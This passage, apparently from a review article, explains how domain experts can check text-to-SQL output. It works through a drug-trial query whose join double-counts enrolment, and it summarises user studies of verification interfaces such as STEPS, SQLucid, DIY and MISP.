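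4. Once the user confirms the matches, the system discards the irrelevant parts of the schema and begins to build the query.

Twelve participants each completed six BIRD tasks with QueryGenie and six with Vanna, a more conventional assistant. Both assistants used GPT-4o. Participants got 90.3% of the tasks right with QueryGenie and 66.7% with Vanna, but took 203 seconds per task instead of 130. This is evidence that participants' answers improved, as well as their opinions of them, although the study was small and used set tasks. QueryGenie also let participants inspect and edit each step of the SQL, and Chen and colleagues did not test the matching step separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

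Column matching would probably not have caught the T4 error. The interface would have correctly matched "people" to the enrolment column, but the query lacked a condition on the status column, and no word in the physician's question refers to status.

### Choosing between readings

*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) uses GPT-4o to generate up to 50 candidate queries for the same question, runs them all and groups those that return similar results. It then looks for the SQL clauses that best distinguish the groups and offers the user one yes-or-no decision at a time, such as whether the query should include a particular column. After each decision, the system removes the candidates that conflict with it, regroups the rest and repeats the process until one query remains.

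To keep the number of decisions low, the system prefers the decision Z with the highest expected information gain:

IG(Z) = H − Σ P(Z = v)·H(v)

Here H is the current uncertainty about which reading the user intends, P(Z = v) is the probability that the user gives answer v, and H(v) is the uncertainty left after that answer. With eight equally likely readings, H is 3 bits. A decision that splits them four and four removes 1 bit, while one that separates a single reading from the other seven removes 0.54 bits on average.

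Twelve computer science students and professionals tried the system on five ambiguous questions. Four said they had not noticed an ambiguity until they saw the alternatives. One of them realised that films "lasting two hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. But seven participants failed at least once to find the interpretation they had started with, and several felt constrained by the fixed set of options. The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the system improves accuracy. All the participants knew some SQL, but a physician would need the clauses in ordinary language.

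### Questions the database cannot answer

Sometimes none of the readings is right because the database does not contain the answer. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, would decline to write SQL for 80 unanswerable or ambiguous questions about a cancer database, ten in each of eight categories. When given explicit rules and examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, the model declined about 80% of the time.

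The model recognised nearly all the questions that no column could answer, such as one about a protein's 3D structure. It recognised only half of the questions about values missing from an existing column, such as genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues". The schema does not list every stored value, so it gave the model little information for spotting missing ones. The model did worst when several columns could fit, as with a request for a gene's "score", and recognised at most three of those ten questions. Newer models that can search the data first should do better on missing values.

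Missing data is a particular hazard for a domain expert, because a query for something the database never recorded may return a plausible zero. The right response depends on why the question can't be answered as asked, and *ABISS* (2026) tests text-to-SQL systems partly on whether they can diagnose this. If several columns fit, the system should ask which one the user means. Asking doesn't help when the database lacks the information, but an assistant that also has documents can search those instead and tell the expert it has done so.

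### Goals that the question leaves out

Two people can type the same question and want different things from the answer. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DRACULA* with 19 computer science researchers and an assistant that writes reports from scientific papers. Before writing, the assistant proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers ticked the ones they wanted. Their choices for the same query differed because they had goals that the query did not mention.

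The evidence for this comes mainly from a follow-up five months later, when 18 of the researchers made their choices again for four of their own earlier queries. The match between their old and new choices scored 0.67, where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-5, working from each person's past choices, predicted the original selections almost as well (0.66). One researcher had first wanted a report on fall detection to open with definitions for its audience, but the second time rejected them as unnecessary because they "already know what a fall is".

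Stored preferences are therefore an imperfect substitute for asking the user. A physician deciding whether to prescribe drug A needs data on the people who have actually taken it, but the same physician planning a new trial might also want T4's target. The DRACULA choices concerned the content and style of reports, so they show what users found useful, not whether the reports were accurate.

### Questions, assumptions or options

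An interface can settle what a question means by asking the expert to clarify it, listing its assumptions for the expert to edit, or offering a choice of interpretations.

| Form | Cost to the expert | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Writing a reply, often several times | Ambiguities the model does not detect or stops asking about |
| Editable assumptions | Reading every line, including obvious ones | Assumptions the model leaves out, or that the expert skims past |
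| Candidate readings | Comparing options that may differ subtly | The intended reading, if the model did not generate it |

In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared open-ended questions with multiple choice, using a simulated user and OpenAI's o4-mini. Their multiple-choice version handles each ambiguous phrase separately and has a slider for vague quantities such as a "high" amount. Accuracy was similar, at 42% for multiple choice and 44% for open-ended questions, but multiple choice took roughly half the effort, measured by how much the user had to read and write. Accuracy was much lower, at 29%, when the system listed interpretations of the whole question instead. Such lists grow quickly, since three ambiguous phrases with three meanings each produce 27 combinations.

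Multiple choice doesn't help with an ambiguity the model has missed. GPT-6 Sol found every ambiguity and every reading of each in only 41% of the ARCS tasks. No model produced a complete list with no spurious ambiguities in more than 14% of tasks.

For errors like T4, a list of assumptions looks more promising, provided that it covers what the drafted query does and not just the points the model was unsure about. When the models in Xu and colleagues' tests stated their interpretation, the statement matched the SQL at least 99% of the time. An assumption listed as "includes trials of any status" would expose the T4 error even if the model had not identified status as an issue. Preferring the list is a judgement, since none of these studies compared all three forms with domain experts, and the editable assumptions that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested gave users more control without clearly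 improving accuracy.

Candidate readings are most useful when the expert can see the answer each one produces. Xu and colleagues' own method first decides whether a request is ambiguous. If it is, the system answers each reading and shows one answer with the others as alternatives. This took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking the user first, though the simulated user always recognised the intended reading. A real expert who sees the numbers before choosing might favour the reading with the more convenient result. When a definition is contested, showing the readings before the numbers may be safer.

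Hiding a choice because it doesn't change the result is also risky. *AskWise* gives the example of a pending order with no recorded amount. Total revenue is $100 whether or not the query includes pending orders, because SQL skips missing values when it adds up a column. If someone later fills in $50, the total becomes $150 if the query includes pending orders but stays at $100 if it doesn't. Similarly, if T4's enrolment field were blank, including T4 would make no difference until someone entered the target.

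After the expert has chosen, the system should keep the original question and add the choice as a separate clause. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this produced the right result 80.7% of the time. Having a model rewrite the question to include the choice lowered that rate by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points, usually because the rewrite lost some other requirement, such as a formula or a column. The clause also needs a scope. "Only completed trials" is right for counting participants, but the document search should still include T4, because a liver injury among people already enrolled in it would matter to the physician.

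## Reading and repairing the SQL

After the physician decides that only completed trials count, the assistant adds a condition on status, and the total falls to 850, which is still 500 too high. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google) calls silent errors like this "deceptive failures". It treats checking whether a query satisfies the question as a separate task from writing the query. A person can do this check too, and much of it requires less knowledge of SQL than one might expect.

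### What each clause does

The query that returns 850 looks like this:

```
SELECT SUM(t.enrolment)
FROM trials AS t
JOIN sites AS s ON s.trial_id = t.trial_id
WHERE t.drug = 'A'
  AND t.status = 'Completed'
  AND s.region = 'Europe'
```

The logical order of the steps differs from the order of the lines. FROM comes first and takes the table of trials, with "t" as its short name. JOIN adds the table of sites, and the condition after ON pairs each trial with every site that has the same trial identifier. WHERE then keeps only the rows that meet all three conditions. SELECT comes last, although it is written first, and SUM adds up the enrolment figures in the remaining rows.

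Replacing the first line with `SELECT t.trial_id, t.enrolment, s.city` displays those rows instead of adding them up:

| Trial | Enrolment | Site |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100 | Lyon |
| T1 | 100 | Oslo |
| T2 | 200 | Madrid |
| T2 | 200 | Vienna |
| T2 | 200 | Prague |
| T3 | 50 | Porto |

The join returns six rows for three trials, one for each trial site. It repeats a trial's total enrolment on each of its rows, so the sum is 100×2 + 200×3 + 50×1 = 850.

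### Checking the query in pieces

A reviewer who doesn't already know where the mistake is can look for it as follows:

1. Match each part of the question to a clause, and each clause to a part of the question.
2. Run the query in pieces, adding one table or condition at a time.
3. Compare the number of rows after each piece with the number expected.
4. Compare a few rows with their original sources.
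5. Change one thing, predict the effect, and run the query again.

Matching each part of the question to a clause in the SQL would have caught the T4 error. In the original query, "people" matched the sum, "drug A" matched a condition, and "European" matched the join and the region, but nothing matched "took part". This check doesn't catch the join error, because every part of the question about participants now has a clause.

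Running the pieces does catch it:

| Query so far | Rows | Different trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of drug A | 4 | 4 |
| Only completed trials | 3 | 3 |
| Joined to their European sites | 6 | 3 |

Unlike a WHERE condition, a join can add rows, and here it doubles them to six. Six rows would be right for a question about how many sites took part. But each row represents a site, so adding up a trial-level figure across the rows is a mistake.

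Spot-checking rows against the published reports can catch a column that holds something unexpected, such as recruitment targets instead of actual enrolment figures. It is less useful for catching a wrong total, because accurate rows can still add up to one. In this example, T2's figure of 200 matches the published report, and every other row in the table is also correct. It also helps to look for trials missing from the table.

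Many database users already work this way. Gathani, Lim and Battle (2020), in *Debugging Database Queries*, interviewed 20 of them, half students and half professionals. All 20 broke a difficult query into simpler components and got one working before moving on to the next, mostly by hand. When a query ran but its result looked wrong, they looked for missing values and duplicates, and checked whether the result was empty and how many rows each component returned. Their tools didn't report these things by default, so some people exported the results to Excel and filtered them there. Others tried the query on a small set of made-up data.

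Most of the people interviewed described how they fix queries they wrote themselves, and the interviews did not measure how often the method works. But software can easily compute the four warning signs, and an interface could show them beside every step.

Gathani and colleagues also reviewed 112 papers and tools. One technique they describe, "why not" debugging, could suit a domain expert well. The user names a record that is missing from the result, and the software finds the part of the query that removed it. A physician who knew that T3 had a site in Porto could ask, without reading any SQL, why it was missing. None of the commercial debugging tools in the review seemed to offer this. One database specialist warned that giving the software suitable examples might be no easier than checking the query piece by piece.

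### Counting each trial once

The repair is to test whether a trial has a European site without attaching the sites to it:

```
SELECT SUM(t.enrolment)
FROM trials AS t
WHERE t.drug = 'A'
  AND t.status = 'Completed'
  AND EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM sites AS s
    WHERE s.trial_id = t.trial_id
      AND s.region = 'Europe'
  )
```

SELECT, FROM and the first two conditions work as before. EXISTS is true for a trial if the smaller query in brackets finds at least one row. That query searches the sites table for a site that belongs to the current trial and is in Europe. The 1 after its SELECT is a placeholder, because EXISTS checks whether a row exists and ignores its contents. A trial passes whether it has one European site or three, and it stays a single row either way.

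The physician can predict the new query's result before running it. Removing one extra copy of T1 and two of T2 should lower the total by 100 + 400, and the query does return 350.

A shorter repair, `SUM(DISTINCT t.enrolment)`, also returns 350 but is wrong. It adds each different enrolment figure once, which works here only because 100, 200 and 50 are all different. If T3 had also enrolled 100 people, the right total would be 400, but this version would return 300. A correct number is therefore weak evidence of a correct query, as Zhu and Choi found when they tested rewarded queries on other data. The physician should confirm that there are three rows, one for each trial.

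The corrected query counts every participant in any trial with a European site, a choice that only the physician can judge. If T2 had also run in Canada, the total would include its Canadian participants.

### Tools for reading and changing a query

A person who knows SQL can edit the query directly, which gives complete control. But the query doesn't show the data, so a reader who doesn't know that a trial can have several sites may see nothing wrong with the join. Researchers have built several alternatives, most of them for people who can't read SQL.

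**Editable explanations.** Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS. It splits a query into clauses, arranges them in the order of execution and translates each into a sentence. In this style, the query that returned 850 would become roughly:

1. Merge the data in trials and sites.
2. Keep the records where drug is A, status is Completed and region is Europe.
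3. Return the sum of enrolment.

The user can change, add or delete a step. If the edit only swaps a column name or a value, STEPS makes the same swap in the SQL. For a more complicated edit, a trained model rewrites only the clause that the step describes. This avoids regenerating the whole query, which can introduce errors in parts that were right.

Fixed rules produce the sentences, so the sentences describe the query that will run, whereas a language model's explanation may describe the intended query rather than the one it wrote. An accurate explanation can still omit important details. For example, the word "merge" doesn't show that T2 now appears three times.

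Deleting step 1 wouldn't help either. Step 2 would still mention the region, which is in the sites table. STEPS automatically joins any table that a step refers to, so it would add the join again and the total would still be 850.

STEPS can also misinterpret an edit. In one test, an edited step was supposed to keep categories whose total therapy cost exceeded 1,000. The model wrote a WHERE clause, which filters individual rows, instead of a HAVING clause, which can filter groups by their totals. Real users had trouble when they used a column name that appeared in several tables without specifying which table they meant.

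**Explanations linked to data.** *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) added the data to these explanations. When the user hovers over a column name in a step, SQLucid opens the column's table and highlights the column. When the user clicks a step's number, SQLucid combines that step with all earlier ones into a temporary query, runs it on the full database and displays the result. Clicking step 2 of the drug A explanation would display the six rows.

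Tian and colleagues illustrate SQLucid with an invented social scientist who wants to know which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. SQLucid's explanation shows that the query keeps only January flights and ignores the year. The social scientist changes "January" to "between January and March", adds a step for the year and generates a new query. The social scientist also checks how the query merged two tables by comparing a few merged records with the originals, and concludes that they are consistent. The same check would miss the repeated trials for drug A, because every merged record there is also consistent with the originals. A SQLucid user would have to notice the repeats or count the rows.

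**Sample data.** *DIY* (Debug-It-Yourself; Narechania and colleagues, 2021) gives the user a small but relevant part of the database to experiment with. It shows which words in the question correspond to which parts of the query, and the user can correct a match from a drop-down menu. It also explains the query step by step and shows each step's result on the sample, which is small enough for the user to redo the calculation by hand.

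With three trials and six sites, a physician could do that sum in a few seconds. But if the sample contains only one site for each trial, the faulty query gives the right answer on the sample and the wrong one on the full database. SQLucid uses the full data because people can also get confused when results from a sample differ from those from the full database. The drop-down menus can replace a column or a value but can't restructure a join.

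**Diagrams.** *QueryVis* (Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2020) generates a diagram of a query's logic, even for queries nested several levels deep. Khoury College's *The story of QueryVis, not just another visual programming language* compares the diagrams to chunks of a spreadsheet connected by arrows. *SQLVis* (Miedema and Fletcher, 2021) represents queries visually for people learning SQL.

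A diagram can make it easier to see that a query links the wrong tables or nests a condition at the wrong level. But a diagram based only on the query's text would look the same whether each trial had one site or fifty. One person Gathani and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that schema diagrams show how tables link but not how an early part of a query affects a later part.

*Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao et al., 2019) presents MISP, a system that asks the user questions while it writes the query. It estimates where it may be wrong and asks, for example, whether the query should consider a certain column. The user's answer changes how likely the model is to use that column as it continues. The user doesn't need to know SQL, but the model chooses what to check, so the user may never be asked about a join that the model is confident in.

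The table below compares these approaches on three errors. The first two are the T4 error and the repeated trials. In the third, the database records Porto's region as "EU", so the condition on "Europe" drops T3 without warning. The entries are inferences from how the tools work, not test results.

| What the user sees | No condition on status | Repeated trials | T3 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL text | Visible to someone who reads SQL | Visible only to someone who also knows the data | Hidden |
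| STEPS explanation | Visible, as no step mentions status | Hidden | Hidden |
| SQLucid's step results | Visible | Visible in the rows | Visible if the user expects T3 |
| DIY's sample | Visible | Visible if the sample has a trial with several sites | Visible if the sample includes T3 |
| Diagram | Visible, as status is absent | Hidden | Hidden |
| MISP's questions | Visible only if the model asks | Hidden | Hidden |

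The kind of mistake in the last column is common even among careful users. When a developer of SQLucid attempted 100 tasks with it, one failure came from searching for the citizenship "French" in a database that stored "France".

Showing the result of each step seems to be the best single addition for a domain expert, because it exposes errors that no description of the query would reveal. In a study by SQLucid's developers, people also completed more tasks correctly with SQLucid than with DIY or MISP, although that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing step results.

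### How analysts check an AI's work

Reviewing a query that an AI wrote is different from fixing one's own. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 people at a large software company judge answers that OpenAI's Code Interpreter had produced in 2023 for ten tasks, eight of which contained errors. The code was Python, but it did much of what SQL does, such as filtering, grouping and counting. Participants could read an explanation and the code, and open the original data and intermediate tables.

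In 41 of the 52 checks, people began with the procedure, reading the explanation or the code to find out what the AI had done. In the rest, they began with the data and asked whether the values made sense. People often switched between the two approaches after spotting a possible problem. In 17 of 31 such cases, they turned to the data to investigate it.

The researchers published the sequence of actions in every check, but not the share of correct verdicts. According to those sequences, participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks where the analysis was wrong, and in 6 of the 13 where it was right. Some of the problems they noticed may not have been the actual error, so 28 of 39 is probably an upper limit on how often they found it. They also had reason to be suspicious, since the tutorial had just shown them an AI mistake.

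Two participants reached the wrong conclusion because they relied on the AI's explanation and code. One was checking a count of the products that customers bought in November and later returned, but the AI had counted units instead of distinct products. The participant looked at the original data but used the explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The result matched, so the participant accepted it. The other was sceptical of a table of flights at first, but became more confident after comparing it with the explanation and code.

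The same thing could easily happen with drug A. If a physician reads that the query adds up enrolment for completed trials with European sites, and then adds up the six rows, they will get 850 and find no discrepancy. The expected number of trials has to come from another source, such as a trial registry, a published review or the physician's own knowledge.

The task about flights contained nearly the same mistake as the join. It asked how many flights arrived in a city, and the AI counted rows in a table of bookings instead of distinct flight codes. One participant investigated because 2,800 flights seemed like a lot for one day. Another checked the result table after suspecting that the AI hadn't grouped the rows by flight code. Subject knowledge also helped a participant who noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Such knowledge works best when a result is implausible, so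 it would help less with the count of 850 trial participants, which is plausible.

Row counts can also raise false alarms. One participant found that the number of rows in a merged table didn't match a quick mental estimate, but the AI's answer to that task was correct. A mismatch is a reason to look at the rows, but it doesn't prove that the query is wrong.

People who didn't know Python could still do some of this checking. One worked out the steps in SQL and compared them with the AI's explanation. Another, who couldn't follow the code, was unsure how the AI had produced the intermediate tables, so relied more on the original data. Gu and colleagues recommend marking clearly which parts of the display the AI generated and which the software calculated. For a physician looking at the six rows, it matters that they came from the database, not from a model's description of it.

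### Experts who know the subject but not SQL

The participants in Gu and colleagues' study analysed data at work, which many physicians and historians don't do. *Changing the Paradigm from Dynamic Queries to LLM-generated SQL Queries* (2025) proposes an interface for physicians who want to explore France's national health database. The database has more than 3,000 variables, with names like BEN_AMA_COD for a patient's age, too many for each to have its own slider or menu on a screen. A physician would type a request, and a language model would return a query that the physician could edit, save and share. The interface would also show a plain-language explanation and a list of the model's assumptions beside the query.

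In the prototype's example, the request is for patients over 65 with more than two "care events" in 2022. The query has three parts that do the work:

- WHERE keeps rows in which the patient is over 65 and care began in 2022.
- GROUP BY collects the rows that belong to the same patient.
- HAVING keeps patients with more than two rows.

One listed assumption is that care events in different rows are distinct, even if they overlap or continue one another. A physician can judge this without reading the SQL. For example, if a consultation and a blood test on the same morning produce two rows, it is a medical question whether they are one care event or two. The assumption is closely related to the join error, since both depend on what a single row represents. A similar assumption listed for drug A, such as "treats each row as a separate trial", would have given the physician a good reason to open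 the table.

The proposal's developers had tried the translation step on a single table with an open Mistral model, but had not built it into their software or tested it with physicians. They expect many medical users to have a working knowledge of coding and databases. This may be optimistic, since most of the physicians in Lee and colleagues' study knew little SQL.

The design also has two weaknesses. The model that writes the query also writes the explanation and the assumptions, so a misunderstanding could affect all three. If the physician edits the SQL by hand, the explanation will no longer match the query unless the system updates it. Rules like those in STEPS would help with both problems because they derive the explanation from the query that is about to run.

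To make querying easier, the proposal also suggests copying the data that physicians need into a single flat table. This would remove joins from the queries, but might not remove the repetition. If someone built a flat table for drug A with one row per site, it would contain the same six rows, and summing its enrolment column would again give 850. A reader who knew SQL would then see no JOIN in the query to suggest that values might be repeated.

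For an expert who can't read the query, the safest warning is probably one that software calculates without a language model. If the schema identifies the column that distinguishes trials, the interface can display "6 rows, 3 trials" above the result. It can also group the repeated rows, so that T2 appears once with its three sites underneath.

The physician doesn't need to know how to write EXISTS. "T2 is in here three times, count it once" is a precise enough instruction for a current model or a colleague who knows SQL. The physician can then check that the new query returns T1, T2 and T3 once each.

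## Whether checking the SQL makes answers more accurate

The drug A example contains a mistake that a careful reader can find. A real query may have no mistake, or one that a careful reader would miss, so experiments are needed to find out whether checking queries leads to more correct answers. The experiments so far seem to conflict, partly because they compare different things. Most of them also used models that are now outdated, and checking helps less if newer models write fewer wrong queries.

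### A simulated user who knows the answer

Tian and colleagues got the most impressive result in this research by having a script play the user of STEPS, the system with editable explanations, on the Spider benchmark. The script started with queries from EditSQL, a 2019 model that got 57.6% of them right, and compared each clause with the reference query. It replaced each faulty step in the explanation with an automatically paraphrased description of the correct clause, deleted surplus steps and added missing ones. After these corrections, 97.9% of the queries matched the reference. Three earlier interactive systems scored between 64% and 67%.

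The researchers present this as an upper bound. It shows that STEPS can reliably turn a correct instruction into correct SQL. But the script had the correct answers, so the test leaves out the hard part, noticing an error.

A user study also tested STEPS with 24 people at Purdue University. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four wrote it fluently. Each person used STEPS, DIY and MISP in turn, with ten minutes per tool to attempt eight Spider tasks.

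| Tool | Tasks finished (of 8) | Finished correctly | Correct share of finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

STEPS was clearly the best of the three. The 86% excludes tasks that participants skipped or had no time for, and it falls to 71% when all eight tasks are counted. About one in seven of the queries that participants considered finished was still wrong. Participants could view the SQL but not edit it, so the study can't show whether editing an explanation works better than editing the query itself.

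### SQLucid's 85%

SQLucid adds highlighted data and step results to the same kind of explanation. Tian and colleagues tested it with 30 people, half of whom had never used SQL, and again compared it with DIY and MISP. All three tools ran on SmBoP, a text-to-SQL model from 2021, so the differences should come from the interfaces. Of the tasks people finished, they got 85% right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. Their confidence in the final query was also highest with SQLucid, averaging 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.3 and 3.8 for the other two.

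Participants using SQLucid got about 5.6 of the eight tasks right, or 70%. This is a large improvement over the model's first query, which was right in 48% of tasks. The paper's reported rise from 48% to 85% somewhat overstates the gain, because the 85% excludes skipped and unfinished tasks.

The evidence for showing the result of each step is weaker. In a follow-up with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with text explanations alone, 83.5% with step results added and 84.3% with highlighting as well. Participants finished more tasks with the full version (6.4 instead of 4.9) and felt more confident, but their finished queries were hardly more accurate. Eight people are too few to rule out a real benefit, and the tasks may have included few errors that only the rows reveal, such as the repeated trials. The stronger reason to show step results is therefore that they can expose such errors.

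It is also safer to treat the STEPS and SQLucid studies as one body of evidence than as two independent successes. The accuracy figures for all three tools differ by about one percentage point between the papers, both report an average session of 79 minutes, and both quote nearly the same remark from a participant labelled P12.

### No gain over editing the query directly

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports a much less encouraging result. The study compared DIY, MISP and the diagrams of SQLVis with a baseline in which people simply edited the SQL. The 26 participants, who ranged from novices to experienced users, each had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as possible, and averaged 22. The queries, all of them wrong, came from SmBoP and two other models of the same generation.

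| Condition | Queries repaired correctly | Average time per correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 s |
| DIY | 56% | 111 s |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 s |
| MISP | 53% | 129 s |

Accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) did not differ significantly overall among the four methods. Direct editing was fastest on easy queries, taking 32 seconds compared with 96 for MISP. Half the participants still ranked DIY as the most useful.

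The way the researchers counted attempts could have hidden a benefit of the tools. If a participant ignored the tool on offer and edited the query directly, the attempt counted as direct editing. Experienced users ignored the tools about half the time, and one explained that "most errors can be found at first glance." The direct-editing baseline therefore includes extra attempts by experienced users, quite possibly on the easier errors, which would raise its score.

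### Why the two results differ

Many of the same researchers worked on both studies, and the SQLucid study used the replica of DIY that Ning and colleagues built. The disagreement has more to do with what each study compared.

| | Ning and colleagues | SQLucid study |
|---|---|---|
| First query | Always wrong | Right in about half of tasks |
| Compared with | Direct editing of the SQL | DIY and MISP |
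| Hardest tasks | Hard | Extra hard |
| Accuracy measured over | Queries people changed | Tasks people finished |

SQLucid outperformed two tools that had not outperformed editing the SQL directly, but nobody has tested SQLucid itself against direct editing. Half the participants in SQLucid's study had never used SQL, so direct editing would have been almost useless to them.

Ning and colleagues used only wrong queries, so their percentages directly measure d, the share of errors that reviewers fix. For SQLucid, d can only be estimated roughly. If participants kept every query that was right at the start, going from 48% to 85% correct means they fixed about 71% of the wrong ones (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.71 ≈ 0.85). The same calculation gives 37% for DIY and 10% for MISP. All three estimates are probably somewhat high, since people are more likely to finish a task when the first query is already right.

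Ning and colleagues' participants did far better with the same two tools than those in the SQLucid study, repairing 56% of queries with DIY and 53% with MISP, probably because they could always edit the SQL by hand. DIY's menus allow only simple replacements, and MISP sometimes changed parts of the query that the user had not asked it to change. When people could get around these limits by editing the SQL, every condition ended up near 55%. In the SQLucid study, people had to repair the query with the tool they were given, and SQLucid let them add, delete or rewrite a step.

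If this is right, SQLucid's advantage came at least partly from better repair rather than better inspection. Ning and colleagues' questionnaire fits this account. Most participants thought DIY helped them identify errors, but half thought it was no use for fixing them.

These studies are also a poor guide to how much checking helps today, because none reports how often people spoiled a correct query, and that matters more when more of the queries start out correct. If 48% of queries are correct, reviewers who fix 55% of the errors will improve the set unless they also spoil more than 60% of the correct ones, which is hard to imagine. When 93.8% are correct, as with Zhu and Choi's model on the corrected BIRD questions, the same reviewers make the set less accurate if they spoil more than 3.6% of the correct ones.

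### Generated SQL compared with hand-written SQL

An analyst who knows SQL can also write the query without the model. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) compared the two approaches in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. They hired 20 people with SQL skills through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly assigned ten to each approach. Everyone answered the same 12 questions from BIRD.

One group used a commercial system, which the paper calls SQL-LLM, running the now outdated GPT-4o. The system showed the question and the generated SQL together. Users could edit the query, ask for a new one or request changes in a chat, and the query ran only when they pressed a button. The other group wrote their own queries in Snowflake, which had no text-to-SQL feature in its web interface at the time.

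| | Generated, editable SQL | Hand-written SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 s | 629 s |
| Correct answers | 46% (55 of 120) | 64% (77 of 120) |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

SQL-LLM cut the time per question by 31% (p = 0.03) in a model that allowed for task difficulty and reduced the influence of very slow attempts. The 18-point accuracy gap is less certain (p = 0.08), since the data are compatible with anything from a 39-point loss to a 2-point gain.

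Part of the gap is unrelated to checking the SQL, because the system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions for one SQL-LLM user. Without that user, the scores are 50% and 64%, and the evidence for a difference is even weaker (p = 0.14).

Both groups also received hints that named the relevant columns and operations. For example, the hint for a question about the customer with the most orders defined "most orders" as the maximum count of order IDs. People writing SQL by hand could use the column names without searching the schema, while SQL-LLM users could paste the hint into their request. It is unclear which group benefited more, but the hints removed much of the work of deciding what a question meant for both groups.

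The two groups produced nearly the same number of correct answers per hour, but the SQL-LLM group made more silent errors, roughly 2.4 per hour compared with 1.2 for hand-written SQL, given the average times. Silent errors made up most of the wrong answers in both groups, 34 with SQL-LLM and 26 with hand-written SQL. An analyst who can test several answers and discard the bad ones might accept the higher error rate. For a physician who needs one total for drug A, the time saved does not make up for the added risk of a silent error.

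Such errors got through on one of the easiest questions, which asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. A reader who sees only the number 39 can't detect the mistake, but one who knows SQL can see it in the search pattern, and anyone can see it in the list of names.

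Eleven participants recorded usable commentary while they worked. They looked at the schema on nearly every task, so looking at it did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Positive comments did not separate them either. SQL-LLM users were right on 57% of the tasks where they said something positive and on 38% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). For people writing their own SQL, the figures were 65% and 67%. Confusion was a better sign, since both groups were right less often on tasks where they sounded confused.

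The study doesn't show why the SQL-LLM answers were less accurate. The system did not record the model's first query, so it is unclear whether participants missed errors in it or introduced new ones. The flat $100 fee may also have contributed, because participants lost nothing by accepting a plausible query.

The first version of this paper, from November 2025, reported the opposite result, and people may still quote it. That version reported 75% accuracy with SQL-LLM and 50% with Snowflake, and less frustration among SQL-LLM users. When Ipeirotis and Zheng rebuilt the analysis from the raw data, they could not trace the accuracy figures to graded answers. They also found no data from the trust and workload questionnaire that the first version described. The revised paper drops those results, and the researchers have published the data and code behind the new ones.

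### Debugging with a recent model

*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the only one of these experiments that used recent models. The 16 participants were students and professionals, and half had less than a year of SQL experience. Each received up to four queries that ran without an error message but did the wrong thing, along with a written statement of what each query should do.

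The mistakes were hard to spot. One query was supposed to find customers who had visited only petrol stations that stocked their preferred product, but it returned anyone who had visited at least one such station. Another was supposed to find customers whose consumption had grown for three months in a row, but it compared each month with the first month instead of the previous one.

Participants had 20 minutes per task. They could use ChatGPT for three of the tasks but only a search engine for the fourth. ChatGPT ran GPT-5.4 for the first 13 participants and GPT-5.5 for the last three.

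| | With ChatGPT and search | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Completed | 32 | 5 |
| Correct | 23 | 1 |

The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because each person did three tasks with the model and only one without. Even so, the gap is so wide that it is hard to doubt the model helped. But 9 of the 32 queries that people completed with its help were wrong. Participants rated their trust in its responses at a median of 6 out of 7.

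From the recordings, Sullivan and colleagues divided the work into three states:

- **Orienting** means working out what the task asks for and what the query does.
- **Fixing** means finding the fault and developing a repair.
- **Verifying** means testing whether the repaired query meets the requirements.

People moved back and forth between orienting, fixing and verifying, but orienting took most of the time, with a median of 5.5 minutes compared with 1.3 each for fixing and verifying. While orienting, 13 of the 16 made up concrete cases and worked out what the query would return. One participant built a small made-up dataset and ran the faulty query on it. Twelve matched phrases in the requirements to parts of the SQL. In five attempts, people never got past orienting, and they submitted three repairs without verifying them.

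In eight attempts, the model proposed a repair before the participant had developed one, so the participant went straight to verifying it. A research assistant that presents a finished query puts a physician in much the same position. The physician has to judge the query without having done the reasoning that would make its faults easier to see.

### What people kept from the model

Participants often gave ChatGPT less information than they had. Of the 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task requirements nor the schema, and only five included the full query, the requirements and the schema. A model given only the query can explain what the query does, but can't check whether it does what the task requires.

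Some of these omissions were deliberate. Seven prompts explicitly asked the model not to give the answer, including one that requested "just a small hint". Several participants wanted the model to be a teaching assistant or a sounding board, either because they would learn less if it solved the problem or because they wanted to remain responsible for the result. One experienced user withheld the requirements so that they would not influence how the model read the query, which is a sensible way to get an independent description of what a query does. Other omissions may have been accidental. For example, one graduate student realised partway through that the model had never seen the schema.

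In 41% of the 136 prompts, people asked only for help with understanding. In 33%, they asked for a limited step, such as checking their own repair, and in 26% they asked the model to find or fix the error. The type of request was more closely related to education than to SQL experience. Undergraduates used the model's code in 36% of their attempts, compared with 93% for graduate students and 73% for professionals.

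### When the model does better alone

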